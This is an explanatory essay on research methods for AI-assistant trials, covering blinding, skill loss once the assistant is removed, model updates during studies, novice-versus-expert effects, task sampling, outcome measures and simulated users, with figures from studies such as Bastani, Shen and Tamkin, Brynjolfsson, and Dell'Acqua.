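In a drug trial, researchers can usually blind participants, so that they don't know whether they have the drug or the placebo. Paskov and colleagues explain that this often can't be done with AI assistants, because people talk to the assistant and build their work around it. A sham, or fake version, works for software that supposedly acts in the background, but people would quickly notice a sham chatbot that couldn't answer their questions. Kosch and colleagues searched the HCI literature and found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham.

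Researchers can hide which of two working models is behind the same chat window. This removes much of the difference in expectations, but the trial then compares two assistants instead of testing whether having one helps.

Researchers can also blind the people who grade the results. A grader who knows which reports people wrote with AI may mark them generously, or look harder for mistakes. If the grader doesn't know, those beliefs cannot favour either arm, though a recognizable AI writing style may reveal which group some reports came from. Blind grading doesn't remove the effect of the participants' own expectations. If they worked harder because they believed in the assistant, their reports really are better. Blind grading also adds little when a clock or an automated test produces the score.

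Whether a study should control for participants' expectations depends on the claim. A manager buying licences wants to know what will happen to staff who know they have an assistant, so the effect includes those staff members' expectations, provided the expectations last. A developer who attributes the gain to the model's abilities has to show that expectations did not produce it.

### What people can do once the assistant is gone

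Researchers can test for lost or missing skills by taking the assistant away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints instead of solutions.

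Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this and similar experiments. Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but then 17% worse on an exam without AI. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam. Both tools would have looked very successful if judged by practice scores alone. Bastani and colleagues say that students used the unrestricted model as a "crutch". The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, though Fan points out that the trial does not establish this.

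Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had a GPT-4o-based assistant while they completed two coding tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant did not significantly speed up the tasks. On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The "17%" reduction that Shen and Tamkin report is therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score. The largest gap was in debugging, a skill people need when they check AI-written code.

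Shen and Tamkin's planning is a good example of how to use a pilot. Their pilot with 20 people produced a learning effect of $d = 1.7$. They expected this to be inflated, so they planned the main study for an effect half that size, 0.85, and found 0.74.

The programmers used the assistant in very different ways. The four who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the control group. Asking questions may not explain the higher score, because the participants chose how to use the assistant and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged delegation.

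The same difficulty is greater in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had chosen not to ask.

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured learning within the hour, not retention. Some trials in Fan's review waited longer before testing. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied as usual. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard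 deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

So assistance can help or harm learning, probably depending on how much of the thinking the learner still does. Most of this evidence comes from people who were learning a skill. An experienced programmer who starts delegating familiar work might lose skill much more slowly, or hardly at all, but these experiments can't show whether that is true.

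### Studies that last for months

Long trials are uncommon even in education, where terms and exams make them easier to run. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* describes much of the research on AI in schools as short-term, citing a single 20-minute experiment as an example. One of the longer trials in Fan's review, by Alsaiari and colleagues, followed 329 students for a semester. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who got direct suggestions from AI as for those who got only prompts to reflect. Because the trial compared kinds of AI feedback with one another, it doesn't show whether AI feedback is better than none.

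*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field experiment, tested AI mathematics tutoring with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Some students had to get three answers in a row right before they could move on. On its own, this requirement did not improve results on a delayed test. Combining it with the AI tutor produced only marginally significant gains, mostly on material the students had practised in the first exercise. Given the size of the trial, any lasting average benefit was probably modest.

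Observational records cover longer periods. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Fan also reviews, analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if some were getting answers from AI. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over those years may have contributed.

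Trials that follow workers for months and then test them without AI are harder to find. Chen and Stratton's company records track output while people still have the tools. METR's follow-up trial retested some of the same developers, but by then both the tools and the developers' experience with them had changed.

The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* compares studies of different lengths and finds no statistically significant difference in their effects. This is only weak evidence that short studies are enough, because longer studies also differ from shorter ones in their students, subjects and tests, and these differences could hide a change over time.

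HCI researchers have recognized the problem for decades without making long studies routine. In *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research*, Kjærup, Skov and colleagues (2021) searched the papers published from 1982 to 2019 at CHI, the field's main annual conference. They found only 106 that explicitly reported a longitudinal study, which follows the same people or cases over time. They excluded seven others that only recommended such a study. The search would have missed long studies that never use the word "longitudinal", but 106 papers in 38 years is very few.

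Many of those studies were also short. Of the 84 that gave a duration, 28 lasted no more than four weeks, and among papers about new interfaces or interaction techniques, 18 of 21 lasted less than a month. Some of the studies that lasted for years analysed existing social network records and did not follow participants directly. Only a little over half of the 106 papers discussed whether anything had changed during the study. Kjærup and colleagues note that two measurements are enough to call a study longitudinal, though some methodologists require at least three. The example in which novelty fades before users learn is a good argument for three, because measuring only at the start and end would miss the dip in between.

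### When the model changes during the study

A trial that runs long enough for novelty to fade may outlast the model it is testing. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues was preparing a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed. The study's researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

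If an update to the assistant reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. If participants use different versions because they started at different times, the average effect combines several treatments. Either way, a gain that grows over three months could mean that people learned to use the assistant or that the assistant improved.

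Repeated measurement of one group cannot separate the two, because experience and calendar time advance together. A second group that starts later can. Let $\Delta(e,c)$ be the assistant's effect on people with $e$ weeks of experience in calendar week $c$. Then

$$\Delta(12,12)-\Delta(0,0)=\big[\Delta(12,12)-\Delta(0,12)\big]+\big[\Delta(0,12)-\Delta(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of experience and the second is the effect of the newer model. Suppose the original agents save 1 minute a ticket at the start and 2.5 minutes in week 12, while agents who first get the assistant in week 12 save 2 minutes immediately. Experience then accounts for 0.5 minutes of the 1.5-minute improvement, and the newer model accounts for 1 minute. This assumes that the late starters are like the original agents were at the start, which is doubtful if they used AI at home during the twelve weeks.

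A simpler solution is to keep the model fixed. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to guarantee access to a particular version for the length of a study, and to label every change to the model and its settings. Any change in the effect over time then comes from the users or their surroundings. But the result may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Bastani and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and their paper appeared in a journal in 2025.

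How soon a finding goes out of date depends on what the study measured. An estimate that a model saves three minutes a ticket may be out of date as soon as a better model arrives. The finding that people learn less when they delegate the thinking will probably last longer, because it depends more on the learner than on the model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with newer tools that need fewer instructions, since some of their participants seemed to learn while working out what to ask.

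## Who takes part: novices, experts and experience with AI

A new support agent and a veteran may benefit quite differently from the same assistant. So may two equally experienced agents if one uses chatbots every day and the other has never used one. Skill in the task and skill in using AI are separate variables, and researchers who record only one can mistakenly attribute the other's effect to it.

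Suppose that without the assistant, a new agent takes 20 minutes per ticket and a veteran takes 10. The invented figures below show the minutes saved per ticket.

| | Little experience with AI | Much experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| New agent | 2 | 7 |
| Veteran | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the new agents in a trial are recent graduates who use chatbots daily, and the veterans rarely use them. With the assistant, the new agents save seven minutes a ticket and the veterans lose one, so the novices gain eight minutes more than the veterans. But among people with the same experience of AI, novices gain only three to five minutes more. A company that relies on this trial and gives the assistant to new hires who have never used AI will save two minutes a ticket instead of seven.

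Some evidence suggests that answering questions well alone and answering them well with AI are distinct skills. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and then others with one of two AI models. The estimated correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, and solo ability made about half as much difference to performance once people had AI. People whose messages took account of what the model was likely to know did better with it, but not detectably better alone.

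The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI may be higher than 0.34, because most people answered only about three questions alone. In a subsample of people who each answered six questions alone, it was 0.64. Even then, solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

### New and experienced support agents

The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large company that sells business software. Most were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore, and linked to internal documents. The developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

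The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because two trainers ran all the three-hour introductory sessions and the budget capped the number of users. Managers decided when each agent got access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after access with the change over the same months among agents without it. Access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. Average customer satisfaction hardly changed.

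Simply comparing agents with and without the assistant would have been badly misleading. Agents with it resolved 2.5 issues an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group had already been resolving 2.0 beforehand. Comparing changes over time removes that initial difference, but not the bias if managers picked people who were about to improve. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date on which an agent's company, office and team first got access, instead of the agent's own date, the estimated gain rose to 0.55. The company had also run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. However, the data on its control group were missing, so the researchers compared the pilot's users with all the other agents, which lost most of the advantage of randomization.

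The gains were very uneven. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output and small declines in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. With the assistant, agents who had been there two months did as well as agents without it who had been there more than six. (The 2023 working paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and less skilled agents at 34%.)

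Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern but is unlikely to explain all of it, because output rose after access in the top, middle and bottom thirds. Differences in AI experience are also unlikely to explain it, because the rollout came two years before ChatGPT, when few agents can have used a similar tool. A repeat today would have to account for both skill at the job and experience with AI.

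### Trials in which the strong gain more, or the weak lose

Alibaba has since run a randomized trial in a similar job. In early 2024 it gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an AI assistant for four weeks. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that customer ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Slightly more of the top agents' customers also came back with the same problem. The top agents spent longer away from each chat while they dealt with other customers, which may be why their service got worse.

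The estimated effect on the lowest-rated agents looks too large. Ni and colleagues grouped agents by their past ratings, so ratings in the bottom fifth should have risen somewhat even without the assistant. The estimated effect of 0.81 points is as large as the entire rise in the treated agents' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. Part of it is probably regression to the mean, unless similar agents in the control arm did not improve at all. The average effect across all agents was only 0.04 points.

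A trial in Argentina found that an assistant also narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*). The researchers asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from a fictional boss. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.83 among the more educated, shrinking the gap from 0.55 to 0.14. More educated participants still used the assistant somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed prompts, which may be why the gap did not close completely.

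Small-business owners in Kenya had the opposite experience. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The rest got written business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. In the published version, businesses that had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because in the 2024 version the confidence interval for the stronger businesses just included zero.

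Other studies also found that AI helped more skilled or experienced people more. Cruces and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and colleagues, which found gains mostly among the experienced, and a debating competition in which Roldan found that more able students gained more. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a trial with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled agents could concentrate on the serious buyers, but less skilled agents got slower because only the difficult cases were left. In METR's first trial, however, experienced developers took longer with AI.

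Otis and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much the user has to decide. A support agent gets a proposed reply to one customer's problem, whereas the entrepreneurs each received about two dozen suggestions, on anything from chicken farming to bankruptcy, and had to work out which to follow. Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. But weak performers with the assistant were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising, which can easily lose money. Strong performers made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. Otis and colleagues reached this explanation by exploring the text after seeing the main results, so it still needs a separate test.

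A small study of office workers fits the same explanation. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent on a data-science task for half an hour. Left to itself, the agent tended to build a model that predicted its own inputs, so it reported excellent but meaningless accuracy. Novices delegated the important decisions more often than experts did. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. A trial would therefore have favoured the novices' way of working if it counted completed work, and the experts' if it checked validity.

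Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "expert". The top agents at Alibaba had all been in the job for less than a year, and the median Kenyan entrepreneur had been in business for one year, so neither group was expert in the way METR's developers were. The comparison also depends on whether savings are measured in minutes or percentages. If a novice goes from 20 minutes to 15 and a veteran from 8 to 6, the novice saves more minutes, but both save 25%.

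These trials differ in their models, countries and measures as well as their participants and tasks, so we can't conclude from them that assistants help novices with narrow tasks and experts with open ones. Testing that idea properly would take a trial that gives the same people both kinds of task.

### People who stand in for the real users

Researchers often can't recruit the people a claim is about. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study AI in legal work but used law students because lawyers were too expensive. Students know less law than practising lawyers and may well have more practice with chatbots. In the table above, differences like these separate a saving of seven minutes from a loss of one. When the claim concerns criminals or hostile states, researchers must use substitutes, whose motives are quite different.

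Online participants often stand in for employees. Cruces and colleagues recruited theirs through survey companies and paid them up to about $18 in gift cards for a task that took 21 minutes on average. The participants' jobs did not depend on how well they did. The researchers chose online participants because firms tend to hire people with similar education for the same job, so a trial inside one firm could not have compared groups with such different levels of education.

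Volunteers don't represent reluctant users well. At Alibaba, 18% of the agents with access never used the assistant. If a trial recruited only the other 82%, and the assistant did nothing for people who didn't use it, the trial would overstate the average benefit of giving it to everyone by about 22%. A trial can also understate the benefit if enthusiasts stay out, as when METR lost developers who did not want to work without AI.

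HCI research in general draws on a narrow range of participants. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,768 papers with human participants from the CHI conferences of 2016 to 2020. Western samples produced 73% of the findings, though Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. More than half of the world's countries supplied no participants. Only about a third of the papers described participants' education, and in those about 70% of participants were college-educated.

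How much a sample's makeup matters depends on how much the assistant's effect varies between groups. If the Argentine results are a rough guide, a sample in which 70% of people are highly educated would show an average gain of 0.96 standard deviations, while a population in which 30% are highly educated would gain 1.12. The sample would understate the benefit by about 15%, a fairly modest error. The error would be much worse for an assistant like the Kenyan one, whose effect changes sign between groups.

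The CHI papers in this count predate today's assistants. The large trials described here took place in China, Kenya and Argentina, though the median entrepreneur in the Kenyan trial was 26 and had a college degree.

### Why "novices gain most" needs a much larger study

To show that novices gain more than veterans, a trial has to estimate two effects and then the difference between them. Suppose it has $N$ agents, half of them novices, and gives the assistant to half of each group. The average effect compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The difference between the groups' effects involves four quarters of the sample, and its standard error is

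$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error for a difference in effect between two groups, such as novices and experts, is twice that for the average effect, so detecting a difference as big as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half as big takes sixteen times as many, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The table applies this to an assistant that saves two minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes, one ticket per agent and 80% power.

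| Novices save | Veterans save | Agents needed to detect the average saving | Agents needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 0 min | 283 | 283 |
| 3 min | 1 min | 283 | 1,130 |
| 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 283 | 4,520 |

Gelman considers the ratio in the last row a reasonable default. At that ratio, a trial with 283 agents would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference, and a trial that did detect it would overstate its size more than threefold on average. If novices are a fifth of the sample rather than half, the trial needs 56% more people than the last column shows.

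Smaller trials can be enough if the effects are very large. The average gain in the Argentine trial was about one standard deviation, which could have been detected with about 30 people. By the same formula, detecting the difference between the education groups required about 750 people, and the trial had 1,174.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by testing each group separately. If novices save 2.2 minutes and veterans 1.4, each with a standard error of one minute, the difference is 0.8 minutes with a standard error of 1.4, which is no evidence that the groups differ. But because only the novices' saving is statistically significant, researchers may wrongly report that only novices benefit. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find differences between groups.

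The number of groups compared also affects how strong the evidence is. Otis and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect varied with past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only past performance showed a difference (p = 0.013). That is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned comparison, although they also found in a separate machine-learning analysis that the effect varied between entrepreneurs.

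### What the remedies do to the question

Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts, who suggested several ways to deal with differences in participants' skill at using AI. Some of these methods change what the trial measures.

In stratified assignment, researchers sort people by experience and then randomize within each group, which stops one arm from getting most of the novices by chance. Otis and colleagues did this with gender and past performance. Stratifying won't give the trial enough novices if few took part, so researchers may recruit equal numbers of novices and veterans. They then have to reweight the average to match the mix in the actual workforce. If novices save four minutes and veterans one, an evenly split trial finds an average of 2.5 minutes, but an office where one worker in ten is a novice will save an average of only 1.3.

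Training participants before the test changes the question being tested. It moves people from the left column of the first table to the right, so a veteran who would have lost a minute saves two. A company should count on a similar result only if it trains its staff too. The 15% gain in *Generative AI at Work*, for instance, is the combined effect of the assistant and a three-hour training session. If the training also teaches the job itself, the control arm needs that part too, or its effect will be counted as a benefit of the assistant.

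Training participants may be appropriate when a decision depends on future users. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts complained that safety studies often measure how well people use AI now, when the concern is how well they will use it after a few more years of practice. Another way to approximate those users is to admit only people who already pass a test of AI skill, but such a study provides little evidence about everyone else.

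Researchers can also measure AI skill before assignment and compare the effect at different levels. The study can then keep its original question, but skill is hard to measure well. People who have used a chatbot aren't necessarily good at using one, and in Kenya earlier use of ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the benefit. A practical test would measure skill more directly, but it would need enough questions to be reliable. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals because they had so few solo answers from each person.

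Chat logs exist only for people who had the assistant, so researchers can't use them to find equally skilled people in the control arm.

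## Which tasks and outcomes are measured

A trial with the same support agents can find that an assistant saves time or wastes it, depending on which tickets the agents get. An assistant that draws on a company's help pages may answer a password question in seconds but suggest a plausible, incorrect fix for a fault the pages don't cover.

The population of tasks is everything a claim is about, with each kind of task counted as often as it comes up. If tasks of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of that population and the assistant saves $\Delta_k$ minutes on each, the average saving is

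$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

The invented figures below apply this to one assistant and three mixes of tickets.

| Type of ticket | Minutes saved | Share in the vendor's trial | Share in the whole queue | Share once a chatbot answers most standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 4 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Billing dispute | 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Unusual fault | −6 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
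| **Average saving** | | **2.1 min** | **0.1 min** | **−2.2 min** |

All three averages are correct for their own mix of tickets. The vendor can truthfully report an average saving of two minutes, but a company that has already automated its easy tickets will lose about two minutes on average.

The loss also depends on whether agents can tell which tickets to handle alone. If they never used the assistant for unusual faults, the −6 would become zero and the averages would be 2.7, 1.9 and 0.8 minutes.

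### Opposite results at one consulting firm

In the best-known demonstration, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. They ran the experiment in 2023 and first circulated *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* as a working paper that September.

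About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could give useful answers to such tasks. Graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for those with GPT-4 and 5.9 for those who also had the introduction. The consultants with AI reached the last task about 25% sooner.

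The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the materials. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. The paper's abstract gives the loss as "19%", but this is 19 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 23%.

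Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what a model does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. Their trial shows that an assistant can make skilled people worse at familiar work, even when their bonuses partly depend on the result. It can't show how often this happens, because it tested this with a single case, which the researchers wrote so that the model would fail. The gains on the shoe tasks don't show the average benefit to consultants either, because the researchers chose those tasks to suit the model.

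The introduction to prompting slightly raised scores on the shoe tasks and may have worsened performance on the brand case, though the evidence for the worsening is weak (p = 0.08). People who learn to get more out of an assistant may also come to trust it where they shouldn't.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve. But newer evidence from medicine suggests that a higher average can still hide harm on some tasks. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases, first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

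The gain depended on the model being right. When the physicians disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one. If one side is right in each disagreement, these rates imply that a citation raises accuracy only when the model is right in more than 57% of disagreements. The questions also differed between the two kinds of advice, so the citations may not account for the whole change.

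### How tasks get into a trial

Researchers seldom draw tasks at random from the work a claim covers. Participants usually have an hour or two, which rules out a project that lasts weeks or a ticket that depends on what a colleague promised the customer last month. Researchers also need to grade the result, so they tend to leave out work where the hard part is deciding what the problem is.

Choosing tasks with checkable answers probably favours AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models' abilities "spike" in such areas because developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Kelly and colleagues warn that outcome measures can create the same problem if they cover only the part of the work that the model makes easier.

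One solution is to sample tasks from records of real work. A support desk can draw tickets at random from last month's queue, and METR's first trial used tasks from the developers' own projects. Records of chatbot conversations are less complete, because they leave out tasks that people don't bring to a chatbot, but they can still show how narrow a trial is. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. A trial that asks people only to assess symptoms therefore covers a minority of what people ask chatbots about health.

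The number of tasks matters as well as their source. If everyone in a trial does the same $K$ tasks, drawn at random, and the assistant's true effect varies between tasks with standard deviation $\omega$, the choice of tasks adds $\omega^2/K$ to the variance of the estimate. Recruiting more people does not reduce this term. For the whole queue in the table, $\omega$ is about 4.2 minutes, so with ten tickets the standard error from the choice of tickets alone is 1.3 minutes. If researchers know the types of ticket and each type's share of the queue, they can fix the mix in advance and remove the part of this error that comes from differences between types.

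Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of standard tasks. These would make trials easier to compare, but if the tasks did not represent real work, every trial that used them would have the same bias. Developers might also train their models on tasks they knew regulators would use.

### When the model knows the answer and the user doesn't get it

People who use a model may still do poorly on tasks that the model does well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

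Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition, 1.76 times those of people using the models, and chose the right action about as often.

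Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, mainly because users had left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A model's answer could also depend on small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

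More of the loss came afterwards. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user went on to name one in at most about half of the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The result for actions matters more for health than the result for conditions. Someone with meningitis who calls an ambulance has done the right thing even if they can't name the disease. Each comparison of actions has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so one of the models could have helped slightly. There was also little room for the model to help, because a user who always copied its choice would have been right only 56% of the time.

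All three models were available in 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would too. The physicians' results suggest that people with medical training can benefit from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Physicians and medical students know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to doubt, so the public may not benefit as they did.

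### What each outcome measure misses

Researchers also have to decide what to measure once people have done the tasks, and every common measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Time on the task | Later repairs, and time that other people spend checking the work |
| Quality as graded | Mistakes that a grader cannot see by reading the result |
| Errors found later | Errors that nobody finds, especially if one arm's work gets less checking |
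| Confidence | Whether the confidence is justified: METR's developers felt faster when they were slower |
| Satisfaction | Wrong answers that users liked, and costs that fall on someone else |
| Long-term results | Small effects, because sales or health also depend on many other things |

As an example of what time can miss, suppose the assistant cuts the average time to close a ticket from 12 minutes to 9, but the share of customers who write in again rises from 5% to 12%. If each reopened ticket takes another 40 minutes, the full cost per ticket is

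$$12+0.05\times40=14\ \text{minutes without it, and}\quad 9+0.12\times40=13.8\ \text{minutes with it.}$$

Counting the extra reopened tickets cuts the saving from three minutes to 12 seconds. A trial is also more likely to detect the faster closing than the rise in reopened tickets. If closing times have a standard deviation of six minutes, a trial needs 63 independent tickets per arm for 80% power to detect the three-minute saving, but about 245 per arm to detect the rise in reopened tickets. A small trial could easily find a significant gain in speed and no significant change in reopened tickets, even though the two effects almost cancel out.

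A single accuracy score can hide which mistakes an assistant makes. If it counts all mistakes equally, a missed heart attack lowers it no more than an unnecessary trip to hospital. *CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Tests of five other models did not consistently reproduce the figure for emergencies, so it may depend on the model or on how the researchers asked the questions.

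**Ceilings and floors.** If a share $p_0$ of the control arm succeeds, the assistant can raise the success rate by at most $1-p_0$ and lower it by at most $p_0$. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI were right, so AI could have raised the rate by at most 15.5 percentage points but could have lowered it by up to 84.5. Because of this ceiling effect, the case was much better suited to revealing harm than benefit.

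The rheumatology trial had the opposite problem. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model chose the correct diagnosis and none of those without it did. Because the control arm scored zero, the model could not have made the result worse. The benefit on that case is real, but it raises the trial's average more than it would in a clinic, where such patients are rare.

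**Graders and fluent text.** Kelly and colleagues point out that AI can also raise scores by making text more fluent or longer. In the brand case, graders who had not been told the right answer rated each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They gave the consultants with AI 1.0 to 1.5 points more out of 10, although those consultants were wrong more often. A study that used only these ratings would have reported that AI helped.

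The shoe tasks had no right answer to check the ratings against, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues hired people with experience in footwear design to regrade the answers without knowing who had used AI. These graders found slightly larger gains than the original graders had, and adjusting the original scores for spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the original graders hadn't simply mistaken polish for quality because they lacked expertise. But the new graders were also judging written answers, and nobody made the shoes or tried to sell them.

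The choice of grader can change a reported percentage even when graders agree about the benefit. Human graders' scores showed a gain of about 1.5 points from GPT-4 with the introduction, and scores from GPT-4, used as a grader, showed a gain of 1.3. These are gains of 34% and 19%, because the human graders gave the control group 4.4 out of 10 and GPT-4 gave it 7.1. For ratings, a difference in points or standard deviations is less misleading than a percentage.

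### Simulated users as a cheaper substitute

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many developers use simulated users instead. They have a language model play a customer or patient, let it talk to the assistant, and score the result. This tests more than a fixed set of questions does, because the assistant has to find out what the user wants.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with simulated patients, who chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far better than the real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing an action, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.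 Scores on ordinary benchmark questions about the same conditions predicted no better. When a model answered more than 80% of these questions correctly, its users sometimes still succeeded less than 20% of the time.

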